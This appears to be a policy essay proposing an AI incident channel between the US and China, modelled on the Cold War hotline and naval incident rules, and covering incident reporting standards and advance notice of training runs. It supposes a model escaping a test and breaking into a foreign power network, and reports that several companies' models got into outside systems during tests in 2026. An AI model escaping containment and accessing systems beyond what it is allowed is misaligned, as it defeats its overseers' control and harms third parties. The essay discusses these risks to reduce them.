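Rivals can use confidence-building measures to reduce the danger of misunderstanding before they trust each other enough to accept limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on two such measures that did not reduce either side's forces. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct line between their leaders. In 1972, they adopted rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships, including a ban on simulated attacks.

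The AI incident channel could work similarly. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and how to stop the model, which might prevent retaliation.

This is plausible, because models from several American companies got into outside systems during tests in 2026. But a government that had ordered a real attack could make the same call and blame a faulty test. The explanation would be more convincing if the caller handed over technical records immediately, and if both countries had already reported less serious incidents honestly.

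They would also have to agree on what to report. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed common ways to measure and report incidents. According to Curi, OpenAI wants these standards to cover both tests and real use, and wants national AI safety institutes to help set them. Sharing incidents from tests would be especially useful, since it can warn another country before the same thing happens outside a laboratory. Companies and armed forces may resist, because reporting a dangerous ability also reveals that somebody has it.

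Governments could go somewhat further and tell each other in advance about very large training runs, just as nuclear powers sometimes announce missile tests. They could also promise not to hack the systems that control each other's nuclear weapons. Neither side could fully verify such a promise, but it might still help, because a government caught breaking a clear rule would face more serious consequences than if there were no rule.

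A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the US defence secretary asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China refused. Officials would be more likely to answer during a serious incident if they regularly used the channel for minor ones.
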